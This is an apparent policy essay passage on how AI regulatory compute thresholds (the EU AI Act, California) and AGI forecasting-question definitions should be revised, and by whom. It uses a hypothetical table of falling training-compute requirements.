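Legislators can also use several triggers so that less depends on any one of them. Under Article 51(1), a model carries systemic risk if tests show it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can consider benchmark results and the number of users, among other things, so it could classify a distilled model this way even if the model took little computation to train. In California, by contrast, a company avoids the strictest duties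 if it falls below either the computation threshold or the revenue threshold.

Extra triggers like the EU's make an outdated numerical threshold less harmful, but they give companies less certainty. The EU's rules became enforceable only in August 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have designated a model by its own decision so far.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, five developers exceed it today, and the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Both this rate and the numbers of developers in the table are hypothetical.

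| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today | Developers who could afford that many at today's budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 |

If nobody's computing budget grows, a fixed threshold will still cover the same five developers after three years. But 20 others will be able to build models as capable as the ones that first worried legislators, and the law will not apply to them. If reviewers lower the threshold each year to follow the table, the law will cover all 25, some of which may be small companies that struggle to pay for compliance.

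Suppose that every developer's largest training run also triples each year. After three years, each developer's largest run will use 27 times as many operations, so all 25 developers will reach the fixed threshold of 10^26. Reviewers who want the law to cover only the leading five would raise the threshold to 2.7 × 10^27. Reviewers who want to cover every model as capable as the original ones would lower it to 3.7 × 10^24. Their thresholds would differ by a factor of 729, even though both groups had read the same evidence correctly.

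A power to revise the number is therefore not much use until legislators decide what the number should track, and the AI Act isn't clear about this. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, which let a company get the same ability from less computation and so could justify a lower threshold. Under the same provision, the Commission must also make the threshold reflect the state of the art, which suggests a higher one.

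Revising a definition through legislation also takes time. If California's legislature acted on the department's advice in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for comments. At the assumed rate, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen almost sixfold by then. Legislators could instead write a schedule into the law, with the threshold falling threefold every January unless an agency chose another figure. Companies would then know the threshold years ahead. But if the computation needed fell only twofold a year, the scheduled threshold would be about 3.4 times too low after three years.

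### Changing a forecasting question

Forecasters have a strong claim to a fixed definition because they have already staked points or money on its wording. The least disruptive change is to clarify a case that the wording doesn't decide. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this when they specified which mathematical papers counted for their bet. A clarification is fairest when made before anyone knows who will gain from it.

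A clarification can also change the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2027, mainly because the Metaculus criteria require a single system to pass every test. If the administrators then clarify that several models from one company may pass the tests between them, and this changes the answer from no to yes, the forecaster's Brier score will be 0.81 instead of 0.01.

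Annulling the question avoids this injustice by counting nobody's forecast. But it can distort the record, because questions often become hard to resolve when something happens that their writers didn't expect. A site that annuls too readily discards forecasts that could have shown how well people anticipate surprises. Annulment is reasonable when nobody can determine an honest answer. If the only problem is a missing fact about training data, it would be better to clarify what evidence is enough.

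Opening a new version of a question doesn't affect forecasts on the old one. When Barnett wrote a harder AGI question in 2020, for example, Anthony's earlier one stayed open. But the new question starts with no past forecasts, and people may keep quoting the old one after its tests have stopped being interesting.

Using several definitions at once is best when people disagree about which meaning matters, as they do with AGI. Grace and colleagues found the 69-year gap between forecasts for all tasks and all occupations only because they asked about both. If they had asked about one, readers would have seen a single date and had no reason to doubt it. But the extra questions take up forecasters' time, and a journalist may still report only the most dramatic answer.

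### What revision costs, and who should do it

When a legal definition can change, companies have less warning of which rules will apply to them. A company might start training a model that the law doesn't cover, only for the law to cover it by the time the model is ready. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying a new definition only to training runs that start after a certain date, but the new definition then wouldn't cover a dangerous model already in training. They could at least require the company training that model to report incidents.

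Each review is also an opportunity for lobbying. France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold partly to help their own companies, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies' lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed. Fewer reviews would give lobbyists fewer opportunities but raise the stakes of each review. California's department may publish the comments it receives with the senders' names, which would at least show who had asked for what.

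Revising a definition can also make new measurements impossible to compare with old ones, as would have happened if Grace and colleagues had rewritten their survey question. Using both definitions for a while solves this problem. Chang describes how scientists checked that electron microscopes agreed with the best optical ones before trusting them to show smaller things. ARC Prize can do something similar now that it reports scores from both kinds of software.

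When a definition changes just after a system has met it, people can fairly suspect that it was changed to exclude that system. ARC Prize had a good defence against this suspicion when it denied that Astra was AGI, because it hadn't changed its standard after seeing the score. People who write definitions can protect themselves by stating in advance what would make them revise. They can also ask whether they would want the same change if the result had gone the other way.

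How far people trust a revised definition depends partly on who revised it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, like a safety standard written by the company it regulates, though the author's interest doesn't make the definition false. AI companies should therefore supply evidence about thresholds but not have the final say.

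In law, legislators should decide what a threshold is meant to track, because that is a choice about whom to protect and whom to burden. They are badly placed to recalculate it every year, but an agency could do so within limits they set. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to change a number. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does this, though only for raising the threshold. Adams and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in thinking that American policymakers can no longer leave such updates to agencies because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on deference.

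Whoever clarifies a forecasting question should have no stake in the answer. On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually also resolves it and may bet on it. A creator who has placed a bet should leave any clarification to someone else.
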